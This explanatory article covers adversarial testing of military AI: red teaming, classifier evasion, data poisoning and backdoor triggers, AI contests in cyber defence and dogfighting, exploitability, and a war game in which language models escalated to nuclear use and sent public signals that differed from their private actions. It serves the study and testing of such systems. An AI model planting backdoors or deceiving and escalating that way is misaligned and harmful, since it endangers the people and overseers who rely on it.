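# Testing military AI against friendly opponents and authorised hackers before deployment

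## What it means to test a military AI against a friendly opponent

Adversarial testing of a military AI system means testing it against an opponent to find out how it fails before an armed force relies on it. The opponent works for the same side or an ally, and may be a rival AI system, a team playing the enemy, or hackers with the owner's permission to break in. Unlike ordinary trials, adversarial tests measure how well the system does its job while a competent opponent is trying to stop it.

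By the middle of 2026, Ukrainian drones were striking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, and Russian troops had begun to paint their trucks with bold black and white stripes. The stripes are meant to fool the image-recognition software that helps a drone find vehicles, and do nothing to hide a truck from a person. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* gives two engineers' reasons for thinking this could work. Geert De Cubber of the Military Academy of Belgium said that developers train such software on a very large number of labelled pictures, from which the algorithm works out which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. For a Russian truck, the obvious cues would include forest-green paint and the letter Z. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that stripes push the truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the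 training pictures. Retraining would take thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint again. A truck with black and white swirls has already appeared. Both engineers were reasoning from how classifiers learn, and neither gave a measured miss rate.

This weakness is called brittleness. A brittle system performs well under expected conditions but fails after a change a human would handle easily. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist, attributes this to computers' tendency to recognise objects by very specific features. A system can fail this way without any enemy action. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that did well in perfect conditions but, as HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical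 Targeting* recounts, failed in a new context, where it was right about 25% of the time. According to Simpson's remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software's estimate of its own accuracy was 90%, which he found more worrying than the low accuracy itself. An operator relying on that estimate would have had no warning. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data rather than the algorithm.

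Some of this narrowness is desirable. De Cubber told RFE/RL that nobody wants a system trained on military buses to detect school buses too. A developer who fixes a system's failure to recognise vehicles in unusual paint therefore has to check whether it now accepts the wrong vehicles.

### The people and stages in a test

Suppose an armed force wants to discover the zebra-stripe problem on its own range before an enemy does. The drone and its software are the system under test, and the people who paint the trucks are the red team. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement from the research agency of the US Department of Defense, uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a red team, which is a group authorised and organised to imitate a likely adversary's attacks. The red team aims to improve security by showing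 what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. Those defenders are the blue team, which here means whoever builds, operates or protects the system under attack. A red team can include software as well as people.

Sparring tests a military AI against a complete competing system owned by the same force or by an ally. In white-hat hacking, the opponent breaks into computers or networks, with the owner's permission, to find and report weaknesses. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines AI red teaming as safety and security evaluation by a third party, and places it within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that software engineers already do.

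Armed forces also divide tests by stage. Engineers run developmental tests while a system is being built. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing as one method, in which simulated enemy forces and adversary AI probe for failure points and analysts then work out how each failure would affect the mission. Operational testing comes later and has the intended users operate the system. For cybersecurity, the department's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and an operationally representative environment, which can include maintainers, network defenders, the help desk, training and written procedures.

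What a red team can learn depends on the stage of testing. In a developmental test of the drone, engineers might fly it over painted trucks and count the detections. In an operational test, its regular crew would fly the same drone, and testers would check whether they still hit the right vehicles. The crew might notice the stripes and pick out the truck by eye, or they might have learned to look only where the software points. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Testers therefore also need to know how the crew behaves.

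The Department of Defense recommends in the guidebook that red teams keep attacking a system after it enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare.

### Searching for failures and sampling cases

Most AI systems are tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers, long before they are tested against an opponent. Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right, which estimates how often it will be right on new cases of the same kind. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, calls for an independent dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The dataset has to represent real operations, account for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike anything in training.

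A benchmark samples cases that somebody chose in advance, and they stay the same whatever the system does. A red team chooses each case based on how the system handled the last one. For example, it might paint a truck, see how the drone responds, and paint the next truck differently. The benchmark estimates average performance over the cases that testers expect, while the red team looks for the worst case among those it can create.

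A system's worst-case performance can be far worse than its average. A recogniser might miss a truck under just one paint pattern in a thousand. Testers who try 200 patterns at random would have about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of seeing no failures, and would then report perfect accuracy. An opponent who finds the bad pattern will put it on every truck, which raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 100% without any change to the recogniser.

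One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a search for weaknesses doesn't measure how often a crew would run into one on an ordinary day. An armed force therefore needs both attacks and tests of ordinary performance. In the manual, the Department of Defense asks for accuracy and similar measures on representative data, and for deliberate techniques for defeating AI in the tests of whether a system survives combat.

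A red team's failure to find flaws is harder to interpret than a success, because the system may be sound or the red team may be poor. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. A red team that only works through a fixed list of known attacks has, in effect, run another benchmark. Laboratory work can instead overstate how vulnerable a system is. DARPA noted in March 2025 that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI under conditions where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Their successes therefore do not show how well the same attacks would work in a military operation.

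### Three kinds of opponent

Adversarial tests of military AI fall into three groups, according to what the opponent gets to touch.

A rival system plays against the system under test in a simulated dogfight or a contest between network defences. It tries to win by making better moves, without tampering with the other system's internals. The matches expose patterns in the tested system's strategy that a good opponent can learn to exploit. Testers score these matches much like games.

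Attacks on perception and data manipulate what the system takes in. The Department of Defense defines two of them in its manual. Evasion is a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into producing inaccurate results or to get round its intended function, as with the zebra stripes. Data poisoning manipulates the data that developers use to train, validate or test a model, and even small amounts can do great harm. *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, by Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, cites an experiment on a system that set drug doses, in which adding 8% of erroneous data changed the doses by about 75% for half of the patients. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden association that has no effect until a trigger appears. Researchers built one by adding pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelling them as speed-limit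 signs. The model then misread any stop sign that carried the sticker, a flaw that a benchmark without stickered signs would not have revealed.

Authorised intrusion targets the systems around the model: the host computer, the network and the accounts of the people who run it. White-hat hackers tested military systems this way before those systems contained any AI, and the practice has its own rules. The latest American rules for the developmental stage are in *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued by the Department of War, a name the Department of Defense has also used since late 2025.

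Intrusion and attacks on data can overlap. An intruder who reaches the training data can poison it, and one who reaches the link between camera and model can feed the model false pictures without altering anything in front of the camera. SABER, DARPA's red-teaming programme for battlefield AI, permits intrusion of this kind. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that red teams may attack host software, communication links and the pipeline that delivers a model to a vehicle, as long as they aim to affect the AI.

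### The 2018 proposal for sparring between allies

In *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race*, a 2018 comment article in *Nature*, the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi argued that such tests should be compulsory and that friendly countries should supply the opponents. They were writing about software that defends computer networks, such as Antigena, a 2017 product that spots abnormal behaviour on a network, cuts off communications to the affected part and raises an alert. Governments were planning to go further. Since 2012 the United States had pursued "active" cyber defence, under which experts may break back into an attacker's system and delete data or destroy it. If AI took over this work, Taddeo and Floridi argued, counter-attacks could escalate beyond anyone's control and, in the worst case, lead to a physical attack.

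Taddeo and Floridi asked for legal limits on targets and on the size of a response, tests with allies, and an outside authority to enforce the rules. They wanted friendly countries to hold "sparring" exercises for AI-based defence tactics, which would be mandatory before any system is deployed. Their models were DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven AI systems attacked one another's weaknesses while patching their own, and the cyber simulation exercises that NATO and the European Union already ran. They also wanted allies to tell each other about fatal vulnerabilities that affect key systems.

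The proposal covered cyber defence, not drones, missiles or weapons in general, although the reasoning carries over to some degree. Taddeo's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) later addressed intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons as well as cyber warfare.

The 2018 text sets no pass mark, provides no referee for the matches, and leaves open whether a system that loses must stay out of service. Because AI learns by experience, Taddeo and Floridi expected the matches to improve the alliance's strategies as well as find weaknesses. These aims are hard to combine, because a system that learns from a match is changed by it, and the result then describes a version that no longer exists. A country that wanted the match to count as a test would have to stop the system from learning during the match, or test it again afterwards.

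### Trust, reliance and the clone

Taddeo and Floridi returned to the question in 2019 with Tom McCutcheon of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, this time covering the whole life of a system. They start by distinguishing trust from reliance. Trusting a system means handing it a task with little or no control over how it carries the task out, whereas relying on it means keeping some control, above all the power to stop it.

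Trust makes sense, on their account, only if one can estimate how likely the system is to behave as expected, and the usual basis for an estimate is its past record. For AI in cybersecurity they think the record is a poor guide. The system may change as it learns, and its inner workings are opaque. A skilful attacker can keep the misbehaviour too slight to notice. A clean history therefore neither predicts how the system will stand up to the next attack nor rules out a backdoor that is already inside it. From this Taddeo and colleagues conclude that trust is unwarranted. They do not conclude that armed forces should leave AI alone. Delegation can go ahead, with controls, and they propose three requirements:

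- **In-house development.** Reliable suppliers should design and train the models themselves, and should collect, check and store the data themselves. A breach at a commercial cloud service can hand an attacker both the model and its training data. The rule closes off many attacks of this kind, though not all.
- **Adversarial training.** AI systems should train against one another, which makes them more robust and brings weaknesses to light. The benefit depends on how refined the opposing model is, so standards should set a minimum quality for the opponent as well as requiring the exercise.
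- **Constant comparison with a clone.** The supplier should keep a second copy of the deployed system under controlled conditions and put it through regular mock attacks to establish how it normally behaves. Monitors then compare the deployed system with this baseline around the clock, and a divergence above a set threshold raises an alert.

The clone is the most original of the three requirements. Taddeo and colleagues stress that it is the same system in a protected setting, not a simulation. They would set the threshold case by case, since a very sensitive one could make monitoring unworkable and a lax one would make the system unreliable. For systems that meet the other two requirements, they think even a threshold of zero might be practical. That seems optimistic for a system that keeps learning in service, because its experience will make it diverge from its clone even without an attack.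 They accept that meeting all three requirements may cost too much for ordinary companies, but want them applied in full for national security and defence.

Comparing a military AI with its clone can reveal tampering that reached only one copy, but not a weakness they share. If a truck painted with stripes defeats the drone in the field, the same pictures will defeat its clone on the range, and the comparison will show no difference. Only the red team's mock attacks could expose that fault, and only if somebody on the team had thought of painting the truck.

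## Contests between AI systems in cyber defence, air combat and crisis games

The organisers of a contest between AI systems choose the shared environment, the rules about what each side may do, the scoring method and the opponent. All of these choices affect the result. A system may win because it is good, because the simulation leaves out something that would have stopped it, or because the scoring suits it.

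The easiest opponent to build is one that follows a script. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a range of computer pilots for a series of simulated dogfights in 2019 and 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes them in order of difficulty. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A more capable one recognised the state of the fight and picked a prepared response, such as braking hard to make an enemy closing in from behind overshoot. Scripted opponents make tests repeatable, but a system that learns the script can win without learning much about fighting.

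APL trained its best pilot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and used self-play, in which a system practises against copies of itself. A system that meets only its latest copy may learn to beat only that copy, so APL's training arena, the Coliseum, kept a pool of past versions. The newest agent played against this pool, and the Coliseum used Elo ratings, as in chess, to match it with strong versions more often than weak ones. Once the agent won often enough, the Coliseum froze a copy, added it to the pool and began training the next version. Such a pool offers variety, but all its members come from the same training method and may share a blind spot.

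A rival team's system is less likely to share that blind spot, because different people built it in a different way. Its builders also have a reason to try anything the rules allow, including tactics that organisers who write their own opponents tend not to think of. Beating every rival still doesn't show how exploitable a system is, because that depends on the best possible counter-strategy, which the entrants may not have found.

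### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

Taddeo and Floridi took DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge as a model for sparring between allies. In its final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven machines competed for more than eight hours without human help. Each machine ran its own copies of the same network programs. The organisers had written these programs for the contest, so they were new to every machine, and had hidden at least one known vulnerability in each. The machines had to find the flaws, repair their own copies and prove that their rivals' copies were still open to attack.

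In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain how they designed the scoring. DARPA first held a qualifying event, in which machines had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs, and the best seven reached the final. It had 96 rounds, and in any round a machine could replace one of its programs with a patched version and launch attacks on each rival. An attack counted if it crashed the target in a controlled way, which stood in for taking over a computer, or if it read secret data from the target's memory. Replacing a program took it out of service for a round, and rivals could download the patch and look for remaining flaws.

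For every program in every round, a machine's score was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was set by the worse of two measures, how many functional tests the program still passed and how much extra memory and time it used. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine had successfully attacked, for a maximum of 2. The designers multiplied the three terms, so a patch that removed a flaw by breaking the program scored nothing. A perfect machine would score 4 for each program, which became 400 points in the published totals.

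Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize (DARPA, 2016). Xandra won $1 million for second place and Mechanical Phish $750,000 for third. In *The Only Winning Move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) used the raw data DARPA had released to calculate what a machine would have scored by doing nothing.

| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
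| *A machine that did nothing (hypothetical)* | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |
| *Theoretical maximum* | *568,800* |

An idle machine would have come third. Mayhem took too long to receive data and was idle for about the last 30 rounds, but it still won. According to fuzyll's round-by-round figures, Mayhem built its entire lead over the hypothetical idle machine in the first 30 rounds. The idle machine's total is probably slightly too high because, as fuzyll points out, some attacks may have failed against every patched rival but would have worked on a machine that never patched anything.

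Doing nothing was a good strategy because the attackers were weak. All 82 programs had known flaws, but the competitors proved only 20 of them vulnerable. For the other 62, every machine received the full security score whether or not it had fixed anything. Price and colleagues found that machines would have done better to wait for a successful attack before patching, since an unnecessary patch caused a round of downtime. In the qualifying event, the organisers had run their own attacks on each patched program and given a zero to any machine that blocked none of them. They dropped this check in the final, where they expected the programs to keep changing. A high security score in the final therefore showed only that the machine's six rivals had failed to break in, not that the program was secure.

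One tactic worked only because of how the organisers had built the contest's programs. The programs were so small that even a slight increase in memory use could wipe out the availability score, so the organisers had padded them with a document and a calculation that served no purpose. Teams found that their machines could strip out the padding and use the freed resources for general-purpose defences, which the organisers had been trying to discourage. Other tactics would carry over to a real network. One team planted an easily found flaw that attackers could reach in their usual analysis tools but not on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Another team's attacks left the victim's processor running in an endless loop, which could slow the victim's other programs.

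Some machines also harmed their own performance. At least two teams badly slowed their own services with faulty patches. One machine withdrew patches that were working perfectly, because an unrelated program was using too much of the processor and made them look slow. Such failures matter for any software that defends a network without supervision.

The day after the final, Mayhem entered Capture the Flag, the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, against the best human teams. The organisers adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that Mayhem could take part. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, told the agency that any finish other than last would be shocking. Mayhem finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams at times. Its victory over six other machines had been a poor guide to how it would do against human experts.

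The programs of 2016 don't show what AI can do now. Later contests in automated cyber defence include the allied CAGE challenges and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025.

### AlphaDogfight, 2019–2020

DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI could learn to fly a fighter in a close-range gun battle. Eight teams, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin, each built an agent to fly a simulated F-16 one-on-one against another.

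In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams faced only APL's computer pilots. The first round had five, according to Host in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. APL had given its pilots to the teams beforehand to practise against. The teams' agents first faced one another in May 2020. The finals that August began with a day against APL's pilots, followed by a day of matches between the teams and a knockout round for the best four.

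At the first trial, the agents struggled to fly at all. By the finals, Falco, an agent from a small company named Heron Systems, was beating every opponent. It defeated Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4 in the deciding match. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the runner-up, which instead used a controlling program to switch between several policies, each trained for one aspect of a fight. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, attributed Falco's robustness to its practice opponents. In billions of simulated dogfights, it had faced a league of 102 agents that Heron had trained with different rewards, controls and network designs.

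Falco then fought a human pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and lost all five fights. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* (2020) reported that the pilot never fired a shot.

Falco's usual method was to turn straight towards the enemy, shoot head-on and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Aviation Week's *DARPA* set out how much this owed to the simulator:

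- The simulator told Falco exactly where both aircraft were and how they were moving. In a real dogfight, an aircraft has to estimate this from sensors.
- Neither side fired bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide that pointed out from its nose, so Falco never had to learn when to pull a trigger.
- The simulator did not enforce the training rules that keep pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid most head-on shots. Both sides broke these limits routinely.

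Of Falco's skills, aiming depended most directly on perfect information. The cone is only about 50 feet across at its far end, so an error of a few dozen feet in the enemy's estimated position would spoil the shot. The near-collisions needed the same precision. The Center for Public Integrity pointed out that a pilot who passes that close also risks flying through the wreckage of the aircraft he has just destroyed.

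The missing training rules are harder to judge, because they wouldn't apply in a war either. But Banger had spent years forming habits around them, and said that a human might be uncomfortable taking such a shot and that the AI would exploit this. The 5–0 score therefore partly reflects how the Air Force trains its pilots. The simulator helped Banger in one respect, because he didn't feel the forces of a hard turn.

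Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, was wary of the result. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he described modelling and simulation as "doomed to succeed". He thought the agent might have been exploiting an odd digital artefact that nobody had noticed.

Some of what Falco did is better evidence about the agent itself. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had broken the minimum altitude almost half the time when they were on the defensive, and the company had worked to fix this before the finals. In the last of the five fights, Banger descended towards that limit, and Falco stayed above it. This was a fair test of a known weakness by an intelligent opponent, although it was only one fight. The organisers did not let the agents learn during the event, but Banger could, and lasted longest in the fifth fight. Five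 fights gave a human very little time to find a way to beat Falco.

### The X-62A: from simulator to flight

DARPA next had AI agents fly a real jet. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Agents from four developers first flew it in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board, but their opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it did not describe.

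Between that first flight and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). This is the best public indication of how much work it took to move from simulation to real flight, but it is a crude one because some of the changes may have added features rather than corrected errors.

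In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots did not have to take over. The Department of Defense did not disclose who won. That December, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat, the AI won routinely "with the way they structured the test". He attributed this to reaction time, but did not make clear whether he meant flights or simulations.

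The agents in these flights had to obey the combat training rules that the 2020 simulator left out. Those rules would have prohibited Falco's passes at 100 feet. The flights therefore showed that a learned agent could manoeuvre hard near another jet without breaking safety limits, but they did not test whether the tactics that won AlphaDogfight would work in the air.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A still had no real-world sensors in the loop, no contested environment, no uncooperative adversaries and no missions beyond air-to-air combat.

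Flight tests in autumn 2025 explored how to train an agent in simulation so that it still works in flight. In the Have Remy project, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, the engineers simplified the simulations and varied them at random, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agents had already encountered. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five of them flew the X-62A in about half a dozen flights.

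In flight, an agent sometimes surprised the crew. Once, when it needed to go left, it banked right and pushed, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The jet made a wide outside turn into a dive, lifting the crew out of their seats. This could be a good manoeuvre that human pilots avoid because it is unpleasant, or an artefact of the simulation. To find out, one would have to compare how often each manoeuvre defeats a missile, and neither the school nor the company has published that comparison. The participants said that evading every missile was not the aim, and in some scenarios evasion was impossible.

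Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. This claim concerns the aircraft's handling. The missiles existed only in software, so the flights could not test how well an agent would respond to an imperfect warning of a real one. Lockheed Martin also said that its engineers could reproduce an agent's in-flight behaviour in the simulator and send a corrected version to the aircraft within hours. If so, each flight also helps find errors in the simulator.

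In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept a target in the air, in a test called Have Heat (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. Earlier agents had received simulated data about their targets, so using a live sensor removed part of the perfect information on which Falco had relied. The company did not say how many attempts failed, or describe the T-38 as trying to escape, jam the sensor or shoot back. Intercepting a target that does none of these is much less demanding than a dogfight.

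### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike the dogfighting agents, general-purpose language models have not trained for the war games they play. Kenneth Payne of King's College London wanted to see how they would behave as national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which each model led one of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

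Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast what the other side would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It picked from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne scored each option on a scale where 450 marked the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marked all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent an accident, and told only the side that had made the move.

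Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline. These are the wins and losses in the 18 games between different models:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when games had a deadline. Without one, it signalled and showed restraint, and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Its opponents did not anticipate this change. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

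For anyone testing such models, this is the tournament's most useful result. A tester who used only open-ended scenarios would have reported that GPT-5.2 was passive. Payne concludes that evaluators should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent.

It is less certain that the deadlines caused the change. Payne wrote them into particular scenarios and did not run the same scenario with and without one, so something else about those scenarios might be responsible. He acknowledges this, but thinks the deadlines are the likelier explanation because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. The numbers are small, but if deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all four of GPT-5.2's open-ended games would fall among its six losses, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Ruling out other differences between the scenarios would require running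 each one with and without a deadline.

Some of the most alarming results came partly from the game's rules and instructions. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was lower but already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" for its erratic play, but the game's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may have been following its briefing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude received the same briefing and kept to its public signals far more often.

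No model used any of the eight options for making a concession in more than 300 turns, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made the models avoid concessions, or that they reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game ended with a winner and players had nothing to gain from a settlement.

A simulated crisis also lacks most of what restrains people in a real one. Nobody dies, and no allies, generals or voters object. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people with the same instructions would have been more careful. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Even so, an armed force would be more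 likely to use a model as an adviser than as a head of state, and a contest between models doesn't measure how often a human would take its advice.

### Project Griffin and the choice of cyber agents

The US Army spent much of 2026 choosing AI agents to defend its networks, and had good reason to hold a contest. In April, 15 technology companies joined a Pentagon exercise in which a hypothetical enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army then listed 17 to 20 possible projects and began with three. Through one of them, Project Griffin, the Army aims to build agents that detect intruders on its networks and act against them.

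The Army's solicitation for AI cybersecurity agents calls for a record of everything the agents do and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). Administrators must be able to undo an agent's actions and set how confident it has to be before it responds to a threat, such as by blocking traffic at a firewall or patching a vulnerability.

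Companies sent written briefs, and the Army then invited some of them to pitch. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in October that the Army had received more than 100 submissions, cut the field to ten companies and chosen two. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Pugh expected the Army to make the awards on 16 October, and that they would cover the part of the system that takes action.

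Neither account mentions a test in which the candidates had to defend a network against a live attack. The process had three phases, with the pitches in the second, so the Army may have run such a test without announcing it. According to the public record, it chose its agents based on documents and presentations. In a separate project described by AFCEA (2026), the Army plans to use AI "purple teams", which combine attack and defence, to assess the security of its networks and vendors. Those teams could act as the attacker in such a test, though Pugh presented them as separate work at a different stage from Griffin.

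A live contest would be especially informative for agents of this kind, because a network defender can do harm by acting as well as by failing to act. The Cyber Grand Challenge measured this through its availability score, and several machines lost points by damaging services that nobody had attacked. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, worries that vulnerable agents would give an enemy something new to attack. Even without breaking into an agent, an enemy that can make ordinary traffic look suspicious might cause the agents to cut off the Army's own users, and a kill switch would help only after somebody noticed.

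## Why a system that beats its test opponent can still be beaten

A contest measures a system only against the opponents that took part. An enemy can build an opponent solely to beat that system, and this opponent doesn't have to be good at anything else. In game theory, a system's exploitability is the most that such an opponent could gain against it.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Every such game has a value, which is the average result a player can guarantee with the best possible strategy, whatever the opponent does. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take turns at any built-in advantage such as moving first, the value is 0.5. Exploitability is then

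value of the game − the system's result against its best counter-strategy.

A perfect player has an exploitability of 0. A system that some opponent can beat every time has an exploitability of 0.5.

Nobody can calculate this number exactly for a large game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that finding the best counter-strategy requires going through the game's whole tree of possible moves. They instead train an opponent to beat the system and use the opponent's results as an estimate.

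Apart from sampling error, such an estimate can be too low but not too high. The best counter-strategy does at least as well as any opponent the testers have tried, so the system's result against that strategy can't be better than its worst test result. Subtracting the worst test result from the value of the game therefore gives a lower bound on how far the system can be exploited, and testing more opponents can only raise that bound or leave it unchanged.

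Suppose an armed force has to choose between systems A and B in a game with a value of 0.5. Both systems have played the same two test opponents, and engineers have also trained a separate opponent for each system to beat it.

| System | Wins against partner 1 | Wins against partner 2 | Wins against the opponent trained to beat it | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5% | at least 0.45 |
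| B | 75% | 72% | 45% | at least 0.05 |

The force would choose A if it looked only at the sparring results, because A won 87.5% of its matches on average and B won 73.5%. But A won only 5% of its matches against the opponent trained to beat it, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. B won 45% against the opponent trained to beat it, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. The sparring matches don't raise either lower bound, because a system that wins more than half its matches against an opponent has shown no weakness that the opponent can exploit.

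This doesn't prove that B is safer. B's attacker may have had less training or a worse method, and a better attacker might beat B just as badly. A fair comparison would give both attackers the same method, computing budget and access to their targets.

The choice also depends on how likely the enemy is to find the weakness. Suppose the enemy fights like the trained opponent in a fraction *p* of battles and like the sparring partners in the rest. System A then wins 87.5 − 82.5*p* per cent of battles and system B wins 73.5 − 28.5*p* per cent. They are equal when *p* is about 0.26, so B is better if the enemy uses the weakness in more than about a quarter of battles.

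Something similar happened in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Its champion program, ByteRL, picks moves with a neural network and doesn't look ahead. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built a program that looks ahead by testing its plans against guesses about the opponent's hidden cards. One version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, making them about even. Rubin then trained an attacker against each program. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against a version of Rubin's program, and stronger attackers might win more often. The comparison is not exact, because the match and the attack used different search settings and different assumptions about the opponent's deck. In the attacks, a version that considered 64 guesses lost more often than one that considered 16, so extra search didn't make the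 program harder to exploit.

When a trained attacker wins little against a system, the system may still have weaknesses the attacker didn't find, just as a red team can miss flaws. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive versions of Solly, an AI that plays Liar's Poker. The attackers' average winnings fell from about 1.0 units per round against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones. The paper treats these figures as lower bounds, since a better attacker might win more. Solly probably did become harder to exploit, but we can't tell from these figures how exploitable it still is.

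### Training an opponent to beat one system

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions, and researchers call an opponent trained to defeat one particular system an adversarial policy. The basic method has four steps:

1. Freeze the target, so that it goes on playing but stops learning. The attacker can then treat it as part of the environment, which turns a two-player game into a learning problem for one player.
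2. Play a game and reward the attacker only if it wins. It earns nothing for good technique.
3. Adjust the attacker to make the actions that led to wins more likely, and repeat over a very large number of moves.
4. Freeze the attacker too, and count its wins in new games.

The frozen target is realistic. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. But freezing also gives an attacker a target that never adapts.

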